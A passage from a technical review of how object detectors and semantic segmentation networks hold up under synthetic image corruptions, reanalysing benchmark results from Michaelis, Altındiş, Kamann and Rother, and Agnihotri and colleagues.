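| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50, deformable | 41.1 | 23.3 | 56.7% | 17.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7% | 20.3 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 50.2% | 20.5 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101, 64 paths, deformable | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% | 17.9 |

Michaelis and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN still loses about 18 points under corruption when given a better backbone, so its performance improves as much on corrupted images as on clean ones. This held for every type of corruption except the blurs. With a better head on the same ResNet-50 backbone, detectors still keep about 50% of their clean performance, so the loss in points grows. They infer that robustness depends mainly on how well the backbone encodes the image, and that a better head cannot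 extract more information once that encoding is badly impaired.

Three detectors with nearly the same clean score lose different amounts under corruption. Cascade Mask R-CNN reaches 41.2 through its head and falls to 20.7. Faster R-CNN reaches 41.3 through a larger backbone and falls to 23.4, while Mask R-CNN reaches 41.1 through deformable convolutions and falls to 23.3.

Still, with the same backbone, Cascade R-CNN beats Faster R-CNN by 4.1 points on clean images and by 1.9 on corrupted ones, so its head keeps nearly half of its advantage. "Cannot extract more" is therefore too strong, even for this table.

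### What Hybrid Task Cascade can and cannot settle

Hybrid Task Cascade (HTC), the leading system of its day, is the best model in the table, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Michaelis and colleagues treat it as an exception because it combines a stronger backbone, an improved head and additional training data.

*Hybrid Task Cascade for Instance Segmentation* (Chen, Pang and colleagues, 2019) describes HTC's new head. In an ordinary cascade, the box and mask branches of a stage both start from the previous stage's boxes. HTC first updates the box, then predicts the mask inside the updated box, and it passes mask features from one stage to the next. Another branch labels every pixel of the image, including background such as grass or sky, and passes information about the surroundings to the box and mask branches. This branch is trained on a separate set of labels, COCO-stuff,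 so the "additional training data" consists of extra labels, not extra photographs.

The backbone explains most of HTC's lead. According to the MMDetection manual, the tested version used a ResNeXt-101 with deformable convolutions, which the paper's main results table doesn't mention. Faster R-CNN with a backbone of that kind has an rPC of 61.6%. (The paper lists Faster R-CNN's backbone as the 64-path version, but the manual lists it as the 32-path version.) Changing the backbone without changing the head therefore accounts for 11.4 of the 14.5 percentage points of rPC between the plain Faster R-CNN and HTC.

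That leaves a step from 43.4 to 50.6 on clean images and from 26.7 to 32.7 on corrupted ones. Five sixths of the clean gain carries over, far more than for Cascade R-CNN. The training changed along with the head, however, so this isn't clear evidence that a good enough head helps. Chen and colleagues train for 20 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 12 in the 2019 benchmark's recipe for COCO. The released HTC model with this backbone was also trained on images whose shorter edge ranged from 400 to 1,400 pixels. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, such multi-scale training added 1.8 points of mask AP on clean images, more than the 1.1 from deformable convolutions. It may matter even more under corruption, because enlarging a photograph to 1,400 pixels blurs it slightly. An HTC with a plain ResNet-50 and the standard training would be a better test of the head. Chen and colleagues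 trained an HTC with that backbone, but the benchmark has no corrupted score for it.

Altındiş and colleagues' study of instance segmentation is a better test of heads because it compares many of them on a ResNet-50. Some results agree with the Tübingen inference. Adding a cascade to Mask R-CNN raised mask AP by 1.3 points on clean images and 0.9 on corrupted ones. The results for QueryInst, a 2021 design that refines a set of learned object queries instead of region proposals, do not agree with it. QueryInst scored 4.3 points above Mask R-CNN on clean images and 4.2 on corrupted ones, so it kept almost all of its advantage, as a better backbone does.

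The effects of the head and the backbone are hard to separate, partly because the two are trained together. The error signal passes through the head into the backbone, so two detectors with different heads learn different features even if both use a ResNet-50. A new head can therefore make the backbone's features more robust, but in a table sorted by architecture, the gain will appear to come from the head.

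The part of the inference about backbones has better support, but the penalty is not fixed. In Altındiş and colleagues' tests, ResNeXt-101 beat ResNet-101 by 0.9 points on clean images, but the two scored the same on corrupted ones. SpineNet-49, a backbone designed by automated search, beat ResNet-50 by only 0.7 points on clean images but by 4.6 points on corrupted ones. SpineNet trained for 350 epochs and ResNet-50 for about 36, so longer training may explain some of the difference.

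### Why pixel change does not predict damage

One might expect a corruption to do more harm the more it alters the image. Michaelis and colleagues checked this on PASCAL-C with the *root mean square error* (RMSE), the usual measure of how far the values $x'_i$ of a corrupted image are from the originals $x_i$:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x'_i - x_i)^2}.$$

Across corruptions, RMSE and the rPC of Faster R-CNN had a correlation of +0.45. Surprisingly, the detector tended to keep more of its performance under corruptions that changed the pixels more.

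Fog and impulse noise show how this can happen. At severity 3, the fog function moves every value about 71% of the way towards the brightness of the haze. Under haze of brightness 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, two neighbouring pixels at 0.10 and 0.20 become 0.46 and 0.49. Both values change a lot, but the edge between them stays in the same place and is only fainter. Impulse noise at the same severity leaves 91% of the colour values unchanged and sets the rest to 0 or 1. In a mid-grey area, this produces an RMSE of only 0.15, half of what the brightness corruption produces there. But every changed value creates a sharp false edge, and about a quarter of all pixels have at least one changed value.

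Altındiş and colleagues' scores for Mask R-CNN at severity 3 follow the same pattern. The model's mask AP fell from 37.1 on clean images to 32.9 under brightness, 28.8 under fog and 14.2 under impulse noise.

Michaelis and colleagues also tried *structural similarity* (SSIM), a measure of perceived image quality that compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch and is highest for identical images. Its correlation with rPC was 0.48. They conclude that SSIM captures the effect of corruptions better. The direction is now right, since more similar images go with better detection, but SSIM is not a much better predictor. A correlation of 0.48 accounts for 23% of the variation between corruptions, and with 15 corruptions a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations for both measures are compatible with no relationship, so neither measure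 is much use for setting severity levels that make different corruptions equally hard for a detector.

### Instance segmentation at severity 3

The 2019 benchmark includes mask scores for only a few models. Altındiş and colleagues tested more than twenty, all trained on clean COCO images. Their paper first appeared in 2021, and a later revision added models from 2022, including some with transformer backbones. One of these, MViTv2-T, kept 71% of its clean score under corruption, compared with 56% for ResNet-50. The rankings below come from these models and may not hold for detectors released since 2023.

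They used severity 3 as their standard because they judged it realistic and challenging. Their averages therefore can't be compared with mPC, which covers all five levels and a partly different set of corruptions. The table lists the scores of two versions of a ResNet-50 Mask R-CNN, which differ in their normalization layers, under each corruption, ordered from the mildest effect to the worst.

| Corruption | Batch normalization | Group normalization |
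|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 37.1 | 38.6 |
| Saturation | 35.2 | 36.9 |
| Brightness | 32.9 | 35.0 |
| Fog | 28.8 | 32.8 |
| Spatter | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Contrast | 24.1 | 34.4 |
| Speckle noise | 19.9 | 23.1 |
| Frost | 18.8 | 21.6 |
| JPEG | 17.8 | 22.6 |
| Gaussian blur | 17.2 | 18.1 |
| Snow | 17.2 | 20.5 |
| Shot noise | 16.9 | 20.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 16.1 | 19.7 |
| Defocus blur | 15.5 | 15.4 |
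| Impulse noise | 14.2 | 18.6 |
| Motion blur | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| **Average of the 15** | **20.9** | **24.2** |

In the mixed test, which applied four corruptions at severity 1 to every image, the batch-normalization model dropped to 8.6, well below its worst score for any single corruption at severity 3. The same was true of every other model in the study. A benchmark that applies corruptions one at a time therefore overstates how safe detectors are when several mild faults coincide, such as in a slightly noisy, slightly blurred frame with some dirt on the lens.

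### Normalization and pretraining

A normalization layer rescales the features inside a network to a standard mean and spread. Batch normalization computes these statistics from a batch of images during training and uses stored values at test time. Detection images are so large that only one or two fit on a GPU, too few for reliable statistics, so detectors often freeze the values from ImageNet pretraining. Synchronized batch normalization instead pools statistics across several GPUs. Group normalization computes them within each image, during both training and testing, so it doesn't need a batch.

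That last property probably explains the results in the table above. When an image loses contrast, the spread of its features shrinks. Group normalization divides by this smaller spread, which cancels the change, while batch normalization still divides by a spread typical of clean images. The gain is 10.3 points for contrast and zero for defocus blur, which destroys detail that rescaling cannot restore. Contrast accounts for a fifth of the improvement in the average.

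Altındiş and colleagues also measured how well models trained on COCO detected objects in street scenes from two other datasets. They used the Cityscapes training images, which were not in these models' training data, and 1,000 validation images from BDD, a collection of American driving footage. They scored seven classes, from person to bicycle.

| Normalization | Start of training | Clean COCO | Corrupted | Mixed | Cityscapes | BDD |
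|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch, frozen | ImageNet | 37.1 | 20.9 | 8.6 | 25.8 | 21.8 |
| Synchronized batch | ImageNet | 37.8 | 21.4 | 8.7 | 27.4 | 24.5 |
| Group | ImageNet | 38.6 | 24.2 | 11.5 | 26.7 | 22.4 |
| Synchronized batch | random | 39.3 | 22.1 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 26.0 |
| Group | random | 39.6 | 25.8 | 14.0 | 28.6 | 24.0 |

Here the order reverses, and synchronized batch normalization does better than group normalization. Altındiş and colleagues suggest that corruptions change pixel statistics, and group normalization can remove that change, whereas a new dataset changes the number and size of the objects. The lead is fairly solid on BDD, at about two points, but it is under one point on Cityscapes. For models that started from random weights, group normalization leads by 29.8 to 29.2 on the smaller Cityscapes validation set. A normalization layer that is clearly better on a corruption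 benchmark can apparently make no difference, or do worse, with a new camera in a new city.

The experiment by Altındiş and colleagues gives no sign that ImageNet pretraining protects a detector against corruption in general. It can't isolate the effect of leaving pretraining out, because the models without it also trained for three times as many epochs, with larger batches. Altındiş and colleagues write that models trained from random weights are more robust to everything except JPEG compression, but this is only true with group normalization. With synchronized batch normalization, the model without pretraining scored 1.5 points higher than the pretrained one on clean images but only 0.7 higher on corrupted ones, and it was slightly worse under contrast corruption as well as JPEG compression.

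### One-stage and multi-stage models

A one-stage model predicts masks in a single pass over the image, while a multi-stage model first finds boxes and then segments the object in each. Altındiş and colleagues conclude that one-stage models are more robust to corruption and multi-stage models transfer better to other datasets. The table compares some of the models, all with a ResNet-50 backbone.

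| Model | Stages | Clean COCO | Corrupted | Cityscapes | BDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | two | 37.1 | 20.9 | 25.8 | 21.8 |
| Mask R-CNN with cascade | several | 38.4 | 21.8 | 27.6 | 24.8 |
| QueryInst | several | 41.4 | 25.1 | 27.0 | 23.8 |
| SOLO | one | 35.8 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 17.2 |
| SOLOv2 | one | 37.5 | 22.2 | 23.3 | 18.8 |
| YOLACT | one | 28.0 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| YOLACT++ | one | 33.7 | 24.7 | 14.2 | 12.8 |

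The first half of that conclusion depends almost entirely on YOLACT and YOLACT++. Both lose about 9 points under corruption, compared with 16 for Mask R-CNN, and YOLACT++ scores higher than Mask R-CNN on corrupted images despite a much lower clean score. SOLO and SOLOv2 lose about 15 points, almost as many as the two-stage Mask R-CNN. RetinaNet, the one-stage detector in the 2019 benchmark, has the same rPC as Faster R-CNN. Having one stage is therefore unlikely to be what makes YOLACT robust. YOLACT came from a separate code base with its own training schedule, and those differences would be the first to investigate.

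Multi-stage models have a large and consistent advantage on Cityscapes and BDD, which Altındiş and colleagues attribute partly to image size. They ran the models on street scenes at full resolution, up to 2048 × 1024 pixels, with settings meant for COCO. SOLO divides an image into a grid and assigns one object to each cell, which works badly in a crowded street, and trying a few other grid sizes did not help.

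In another of their experiments, SpineNet-96 scored 23.8 on the Cityscapes training images when they were shrunk to its usual input size and 31.4 when they were kept at full size. This 7.6-point difference from resolution alone is larger than the gap between Mask R-CNN and SOLO.

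## Semantic segmentation on corrupted Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K

The detector comparisons above used finished models, which often differed in head, backbone and training all at once. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2019) ran a more controlled experiment on semantic segmentation, changing one part of a network at a time and retraining it. Their first version covered Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC 2012 with almost 200,000 corrupted images. The results below come from their 2020 revision, which added ADE20K and brought the total to almost 400,000.

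They did their ablation study on DeepLabv3+, one of the best segmentation models of its day. They trained it on clean images with six backbones: the lightweight MobileNet-V2, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, and Xception with 41, 65 and 71 layers. On Cityscapes they also tested six other networks, mostly from public checkpoints: FCN8s, DilatedNet, ResNet-38, PSPNet, ICNet (a fast network for real-time use) and GSCNN, which processes object outlines in a separate branch.

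Sixteen of their 19 corruptions come from ImageNet-C. They left out zoom blur, elastic transformation and pixelation, and added all four validation corruptions.

### Corruptions modelled on a camera

Kamann and Rother found the ImageNet-C corruptions unrealistic and wrote three more. The first is camera noise that is stronger in dark pixels. For a colour value $\Phi$ between 0 and 1, the noisy value is

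$$I = \log_2\left(2^{\Phi} + w_s\,(N_{\text{lum}} + N_{\text{chrom}})\right),$$

where both $N$ are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $w_s$ sets the strength at severity $s$. The draw $N_{\text{lum}}$ is the same for red, green and blue, which gives grey grain, while $N_{\text{chrom}}$ differs between them and gives coloured grain. The logarithm makes the noise depend on brightness. If $w_s$ is 0.1 and the draws add up to 1, a dark value of 0.10 rises to 0.23, but a bright value of 0.90 rises only to 0.98. ImageNet-C's shot noise does the opposite.

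The second addition is lens blur. A *point-spread function* describes how a lens smears a single point of light, and the smear grows towards the edge of the image in a real lens. Kamann and Rother generated three such functions in Zemax, an optical design program, and applied them to Cityscapes only.

Their third corruption is barrel distortion, which makes straight lines bulge outwards. Software can correct this if the lens's parameters are known, but these drift over time and the correction loses some detail, so a system may do better with the distorted image. Kamann and Rother distort the label map in the same way as the image, so the labels still match it, unlike under elastic distortion. Each pixel of the distorted label map takes the class of the nearest original pixel, because averaging class numbers could give an unrelated class, such as class 2 from classes 1 and 3.

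### Corruption degradation

To compare models, Kamann and Rother adapted the two ImageNet-C measures. The degradation $D = 1 - \mathrm{mIoU}$ replaces the classification error, and a reference segmentation model replaces AlexNet. For a model $f$ and a corruption $c$, the *corruption degradation* (CD) and *relative corruption degradation* (rCD) are

$$\mathrm{CD}_c^f = \frac{\sum_s D_{s,c}^f}{\sum_s D_{s,c}^{\text{ref}}}, \qquad \mathrm{rCD}_c^f = \frac{\sum_s \left(D_{s,c}^f - D_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_s \left(D_{s,c}^{\text{ref}} - D_{\text{clean}}^{\text{ref}}\right)}.$$

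Lower is better for both, and 100% means as bad as the reference. The reference is MobileNet-V2 in comparisons of backbones, ICNet in comparisons of the other networks, and the unmodified DeepLabv3+ with the same backbone in tests that remove or replace a part.

For example, GSCNN scores 80.9 on clean Cityscapes images and ICNet scores 65.9. Under Gaussian noise they fall to 5.5 and 8.4, so GSCNN's CD is 94.5 / 91.6 = 103%. Its rCD is higher, at 75.4 / 57.5 = 131%, because it starts from a higher clean score and drops further. Under fog, GSCNN scores 67.9 and ICNet 27.3, so GSCNN's CD is 32.1 / 72.7 = 44% and its rCD is 13.0 / 38.6 = 34%.

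Because both measures are relative to ICNet, they can mislead when its mIoU is very low or barely drops. ICNet does so poorly under Gaussian noise that a network with an mIoU of zero would have a CD of only 109%, so a CD a few points above 100% can mean near-total failure. Under lens blur, ICNet loses only 0.7 points, so DilatedNet's loss of 7.5 points gives it an rCD of 1,118%. Kamann and Rother therefore leave lens blur out of their averages.

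For noise, the sums include only severities 1 to 3, because noise does so much damage. Lehman, Temel and AlRegib (2020), in *On the Structures of Representation for the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, tested DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-50 on corrupted PASCAL VOC images. Under Gaussian noise, its mIoU at the five severities was 55.5, 43.0, 26.0, 10.5 and 3.5. The average over the first three is 41.5, close to the 43.2 that Kamann and Rother report for the same combination, but the average over all five is only 27.7.

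### Scores on Cityscapes

The table gives the mIoU of all twelve models under some of the corruptions, averaged over severities (only the first three severities for noise). The first six rows are DeepLabv3+ with different backbones.

| Model | Clean | Gaussian noise | Camera noise | Defocus blur | Lens blur | JPEG | Snow | Fog | Barrel distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 6.4 | 26.9 | 49.0 | 70.5 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 47.4 | 65.5 |
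| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 6.5 | 30.9 | 56.6 | 74.8 | 27.4 | 12.0 | 55.9 | 69.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 13.2 | 39.9 | 56.3 | 75.2 | 37.4 | 11.9 | 55.1 | 69.7 |
| Xception-41 | 77.8 | 17.0 | 48.6 | 54.9 | 76.1 | 38.5 | 18.2 | 57.6 | 73.0 |
| Xception-65 | 78.4 | 15.0 | 46.5 | 59.1 | 76.8 | 31.4 | 19.3 | 63.6 | 72.7 |
| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 14.9 | 50.2 | 60.9 | 76.4 | 40.2 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 71.0 |
| ICNet | 65.9 | 8.4 | 29.7 | 44.6 | 65.2 | 34.0 | 6.3 | 27.3 | 35.7 |
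| FCN8s | 66.7 | 6.7 | 18.8 | 31.1 | 61.4 | 21.2 | 11.3 | 37.6 | 36.9 |
| DilatedNet | 68.6 | 15.6 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 61.1 | 29.1 | 12.5 | 34.7 | 38.9 |
| ResNet-38 | 77.5 | 13.7 | 35.9 | 45.1 | 74.9 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 52.9 | 43.2 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 11.0 | 32.4 | 53.2 | 76.9 | 21.4 | 8.4 | 34.4 | 43.4 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 5.5 | 29.7 | 58.4 | 80.3 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 67.9 | 42.7 |

Xception-71, the strongest DeepLabv3+ backbone on clean images, falls from 78.6 to 14.9 under Gaussian noise and 18.8 under snow, but only to 76.4 under lens blur. Of the twelve networks, GSCNN is the best on clean images and in fog but the worst under Gaussian noise and JPEG compression. Its rank in an average over corruptions can therefore be almost anything, depending on which corruptions are included.

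Kamann and Rother observe that the most harmful corruptions (noise, snow, frost and JPEG compression) destroy texture, whereas blur, brightness and contrast leave some of it intact. Image size is a simpler explanation for part of this difference, because they tested at the original size and fixed-width blurs are weak on frames as large as those of Cityscapes.

Noise also lowers scores unusually sharply on Cityscapes. On PASCAL VOC, by contrast, Xception-71's score falls from 76.7 to 56.6 under Gaussian noise, which is close to its 59.1 under defocus blur and far above its 40.2 under frosted glass blur. The corruption function adds the same amount of noise to both datasets, but Kamann and Rother measured a lower signal-to-noise ratio (higher means cleaner) on Cityscapes, presumably because its street images are darker. The ratio on Cityscapes is 6.8 at severity 3, already below PASCAL VOC's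 7.3 at severity 5.

Xception-71 scores 50.2 under the new camera noise and 14.9 under Gaussian noise, but we can learn little about the effect of realism from this gap because the two corruptions differ so much in strength. On Cityscapes, camera noise at severity 3 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 14.4, which is cleaner than Gaussian noise at severity 1 (13.2).

Under barrel distortion, DeepLabv3+ loses 5 to 8 points with every backbone, while every other network in the table loses 30 to 38. Kamann and Rother report this as an advantage of DeepLabv3+. That would be strange, because the six other networks differ widely in design yet lose similar amounts, and no change to DeepLabv3+ in the experiments below brings its score on this corruption under 60.9. A difference in training or in the test code seems at least as likely to explain the gap.

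Within DeepLabv3+, better backbones are usually also more robust. Averaged over the 18 corruptions other than lens blur, MobileNet-V2 loses 38.6 points and Xception-71 loses 33.5. This link is stronger than in Faster R-CNN, which lost about 18 points whatever its backbone. However, the trend comes from differences between backbone families. The ResNets lose 38.3 and 36.0 points, and all three Xceptions lose about 34. The six other networks show no such trend, and their rCD rises slightly with their clean score. Kamann and Rother present the DeepLabv3+ trend as a contrast with image classification. For segmentation at least, *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) supports them, reporting that clean mIoU strongly indicates robustness on Cityscapes and ADE20K.

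They speculate that Xception backbones rely more on object shape and less on texture, but they did not test this. GSCNN has a branch for outlines and still collapses under noise, so such a branch is not enough on its own to protect a model from noise.

### Taking DeepLabv3+ apart

DeepLabv3+ passes an image through its backbone, processes the resulting features at several scales, combines them with finer features from early in the backbone, and assigns a class to every pixel. Kamann and Rother made five changes to this design, one at a time. They trained the original and the five modified versions with the same recipe, using six backbones on Cityscapes and ADE20K and five on PASCAL VOC, where MobileNet-V2 performed too poorly to include. This required 102 training runs. The results for Xception-71 on Cityscapes were as follows.

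| Version | Clean | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Brightness | JPEG | Snow | Barrel distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 78.6 | 14.9 | 60.9 | 68.0 | 40.2 | 18.8 | 71.0 |
| Without atrous convolutions | 77.9 | 7.7 | 57.9 | 67.6 | 40.7 | 18.2 | 71.1 |
| Without pyramid pooling | 73.9 | 18.5 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 39.9 | 17.6 | 69.3 |
| With Dense Prediction Cell | 78.8 | 7.3 | 59.4 | 64.8 | 32.0 | 14.4 | 72.1 |
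| Without long-range link | 77.9 | 13.9 | 63.2 | 64.5 | 36.1 | 16.9 | 71.3 |
| With global average pooling | 78.6 | 9.7 | 61.7 | 68.0 | 40.6 | 16.8 | 73.6 |

*Atrous convolutions* are filters with gaps between the points they sample. An ordinary 3 × 3 filter spans three neighbouring positions in each direction. With a rate of 2, it samples every second position and spans five, with no extra weights. When Kamann and Rother replaced the atrous convolutions in the backbone with ordinary ones, ResNet-101 lost 3.8 points under defocus blur on Cityscapes. They attribute this to blur making neighbouring pixels nearly identical, so that a filter gathers more information by skipping them. This makes sense for blur, but they offer no mechanism for the larger effect under noise. At the mildest level of Gaussian noise, Xception-71 lost 12.2 points without atrous convolutions and ResNet-101 lost 10.8.

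Xception-41 scored slightly higher without atrous convolutions under both defocus blur and Gaussian noise. On PASCAL VOC, atrous convolutions did not help against blur. Kamann and Rother attribute this to the dataset having few small, distant objects, which networks without atrous convolutions often miss in blurred street scenes.

*Atrous spatial pyramid pooling* (ASPP) captures features at several scales by running three atrous convolutions in parallel on the backbone's output, with rates of 6, 12 and 18, so the widest covers 37 positions. Removing it hurts performance a lot, but usually by about the same amount on clean and corrupted images. On PASCAL VOC, ResNet-50 loses 12.0 points on clean images and an average of 12.2 on corrupted ones. The CD is high as a result, although the network is hardly any more sensitive to corruption than before. On Cityscapes under Gaussian noise, Xception-71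 even scores higher without ASPP (18.5) than with it (14.9). Kamann and Rother's results support their recommendation of ASPP for decent performance, but not the stronger claim that it makes a network robust.

The *Dense Prediction Cell* (DPC) is a replacement for ASPP, found by an automated search for the highest score on clean images. With Xception-71, it scores 0.2 points higher than the unmodified network on clean images, but only half as high under Gaussian noise, and 2.8 compared with 10.8 under impulse noise. Kamann and Rother suspect that the search overfitted to clean data. They also suggest that DPC may learn less about the larger scales that survive corruption, because it first passes its input through a single filter with a small spacing, while ASPP applies three widely spaced filters in parallel.

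DPC helped some backbones. It raised ResNet-50's score under Gaussian noise on Cityscapes from 6.5 to 10.7, and on ADE20K it improved MobileNet-V2 on clean images and under all 18 corruptions. Kamann and Rother suggest that Xception-71 may suffer most on PASCAL VOC because the search that produced DPC used that backbone. This fits the overfitting explanation better than the one about scales, since the small first filter is present with every backbone.

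The *long-range link* carries early features past the rest of the backbone and joins them to the output of ASPP. *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2021) notes that such links help a network draw sharper boundaries. They may also carry noise, which is stronger in the early layers. This is how Kamann and Rother explain why Xception-41 improved from 17.0 to 21.3 under Gaussian noise on Cityscapes when they cut the link. ResNet-101 fell from 39.9 to 30.3 under camera noise. Kamann and Rother suggest that only shallower backbones benefit from losing the link, but MobileNet-V2 nearly failed without it, and Xception-71, the deepest Xception, improved on PASCAL VOC.

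*Global average pooling* (GAP), an optional addition alongside ASPP, summarizes the whole image for the network by reducing each feature map to its average. On PASCAL VOC, it raised every backbone's clean score, by up to 2.2 points, and most scores on corrupted images. On Cityscapes with Gaussian noise, it raised Xception-65's score from 15.0 to 18.8 but lowered Xception-71's from 14.9 to 9.7.

Kamann and Rother write that global average pooling (GAP) does not improve clean performance on Cityscapes or ADE20K. They argue that images in these datasets contain many more objects than PASCAL VOC images, spread over the whole picture, so averaging loses important features. But in their ADE20K results, GAP raises the clean score for four of the six backbones, including ResNet-101, which improves from 38.1 to 39.3. They also describe the versions with GAP as generally the most robust on that dataset.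 The number and spread of objects therefore can't fully explain when GAP helps.

### How far the design rules reach

Kamann and Rother use these results to derive rules for building robust segmentation models. They recommend atrous convolutions in general and GAP for PASCAL VOC, and they warn against relying on DPC in low light or in safety-critical applications. Their final rules rightly omit the long-range link, which their introduction describes as an aid to robustness. The next table shows the change in mIoU, in points, from each modification under Gaussian noise. The first six columns are for Cityscapes.

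| Change | MobileNet-V2 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Xception-41 | Xception-65 | Xception-71 | Xception-71, PASCAL VOC | Xception-71, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove atrous convolutions | −2.8 | −4.1 | −4.8 | +0.7 | −0.9 | −7.2 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Remove ASPP | +1.3 | +3.6 | −3.7 | −1.9 | −0.7 | +3.6 | −9.1 | −3.2 |
| Replace ASPP with DPC | −2.9 | +4.2 | −1.5 | −1.9 | −6.1 | −7.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
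| Remove long-range link | −4.5 | +1.4 | −4.1 | +4.3 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +3.3 | −2.3 |
| Add GAP | +2.1 | −1.0 | −5.0 | +3.0 | +3.8 | −5.2 | +2.2 | −0.4 |

Every row has both gains and losses. Some of this may reflect a real interaction between a part, a backbone and a dataset, and some is probably chance. Kamann and Rother call the effects they discuss statistically significant, but they ran 102 trainings for 102 versions, so each version was trained only once. The standard deviations they publish, at most 0.3 points, cover only the noise corruptions and presumably describe repeated draws of the noise. Training the same network twice could easily produce a larger difference, particularly on Cityscapes, which has a small training set.

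On ADE20K, most changes other than removing ASPP leave the CD close to 100%. Kamann and Rother suggest that design choices matter more when a model performs well, and DeepLabv3+ reaches only about 42 on ADE20K. Repeated training runs on Cityscapes would show whether the effects there are as large as they look.

The warning about DPC is the best supported of the rules, provided it is limited to the Xception-71 backbone. With that backbone, adding DPC raises the clean score by 0.1 or 0.2 points on all three datasets but lowers the average score over the 18 corruptions by 3.4 points on Cityscapes, 2.3 on PASCAL VOC and 0.8 on ADE20K.

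All these changes are to the architecture. Lehman and colleagues instead changed only the training objective, using DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC. Normally the network scores background as one more class in competition with the rest. In their version, each object class has its own yes-or-no detector, and a pixel counts as background when all the detectors give a negative score. This raised mIoU from 69.1 to 69.9 on clean images and from 35.5 to 39.5 on corrupted ones. In Kamann and Rother's tests of the same network and dataset, the most helpful architectural change was GAP, which added 2.3 points to the average under corruption and 1.9 on clean images. The two studies average over different corruptions, so the comparison is rough, but the choice of objective seems to matter at least as much as most of the architectural changes in the table.

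*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) criticizes Kamann and Rother for limiting their evaluations to DeepLabv3+. The criticism is wrong about the Cityscapes comparison, which includes six other networks, but it is true of every experiment behind the design rules. Later work has tended to cite the rules more broadly. *Domain Adaptive and Generalizable Network Architectures and Training Strategies* (2023), for instance, lists ASPP and skip connections, which include the long-range link, as reported to increase robustness in semantic segmentation. ASPP does so only in the sense that it raises scores everywhere, and the effect of the long-range link depends on the backbone. The rules are also of little use in designing transformer models such as *SegFormer* (2021), which has neither atrous convolutions nor ASPP and reports much higher scores than DeepLabv3+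 on corrupted Cityscapes images.

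## Newer and larger models under the same corruptions

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (Agnihotri et al., 2025) is the broadest test so far of networks newer than DeepLabv3+, which few people would now choose as the starting point for a segmentation system. It covers 76 segmentation models in SemSegBench and 61 object detectors in DetecBench. Both benchmarks build on widely used open-source toolboxes, and the team published the results of all 6,139 evaluations, which also include adversarial attacks.

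The 76 segmentation models are trained checkpoints of 29 combinations of architecture and backbone, most of which have checkpoints for two or three of the datasets ADE20K, Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC. The fourth dataset, ACDC, contains real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, which the team used to compare synthetic with real conditions. For detection, the team found only two models with PASCAL VOC weights, a Faster R-CNN and a RetinaNet, so the findings about detectors effectively apply only to COCO.

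The team tested the segmentation models on the 15 common corruptions. It tested the detectors on both these and ten *3D common corruptions*, which use estimated scene depth to make effects such as fog and blur more realistic. To save computing time, it ran all tests at severity 3, the level Altındiş and colleagues had also chosen.

### Scoring the worst case

Earlier benchmarks averaged over corruptions. Agnihotri and colleagues take the minimum instead. If $P_{c,s}$ is a model's mIoU or AP under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the *Generalization Ability Measure* is

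$$\mathrm{GAM}_s = \min_{c} P_{c,s},$$

so GAM₃ is the model's worst score at severity 3.

Two networks from Kamann and Rother's Cityscapes comparison show how much this choice can matter. Their scores are averaged over severities, but the arithmetic is the same. Over the eight corruptions in the Cityscapes table above, GSCNN averages 38.6, more than ten points ahead of the much older FCN8s at 28.1. Both do worst under Gaussian noise, where GSCNN scores 5.5 and FCN8s 6.7, so ranking by the minimum puts FCN8s first.

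A worst-case score is useful because an average can hide a total failure, and excellent results in fog don't help a car much in snow. But a worst-case score depends only on the lowest result, so GSCNN could gain 20 points in fog without any change in its GAM. When the lowest results are close to zero, as they are here, a difference of about one point between two useless results decides the ranking.

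DetecBench has this problem. Its GAM₃ covers 23 corruptions, the common 15 and eight of the 3D ones. It leaves out two forms of video compression because running them on two of the detectors would have taken too much compute. Every detector has a very low GAM₃, which Agnihotri and colleagues trace to a few 3D corruptions, chiefly fog and two kinds of motion blur, on which the detectors seem to fail completely. Under most of the others, scores are well below the clean ones but still reasonable. GAM₃ therefore ranks detectors mostly by their scores on whichever of those few corruptions hurts each one most.

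The team keeps the 3D corruptions in the measure because it considers them very realistic, and it reports that averages lead to the same findings. It also found that a detector's average over the 3D corruptions closely follows its average over the common 15, so testing on the common 15 alone, which takes fewer resources, is good enough for most comparisons. The segmentation GAM₃ contains no 3D corruptions, so its values can't be compared with those for detection.

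### Transformers and convolutional networks

A convolutional network computes each feature from a small neighbourhood of the image. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into patches and combines information across them, with weights that depend on the patches' content. Agnihotri and colleagues show their scores in scatter plots and describe the correlations as weak, moderate or strong, so the table below gives directions instead of sizes.

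| Compared with GAM₃ | Segmentation, ADE20K | Detection, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | positive ("some" correlation in one place, "strong" in another) | strongly positive |
| Transformer backbone | clearly better | better, but the convolutional ConvNeXt-B comes close |
| Number of parameters | weakly positive | moderately positive |
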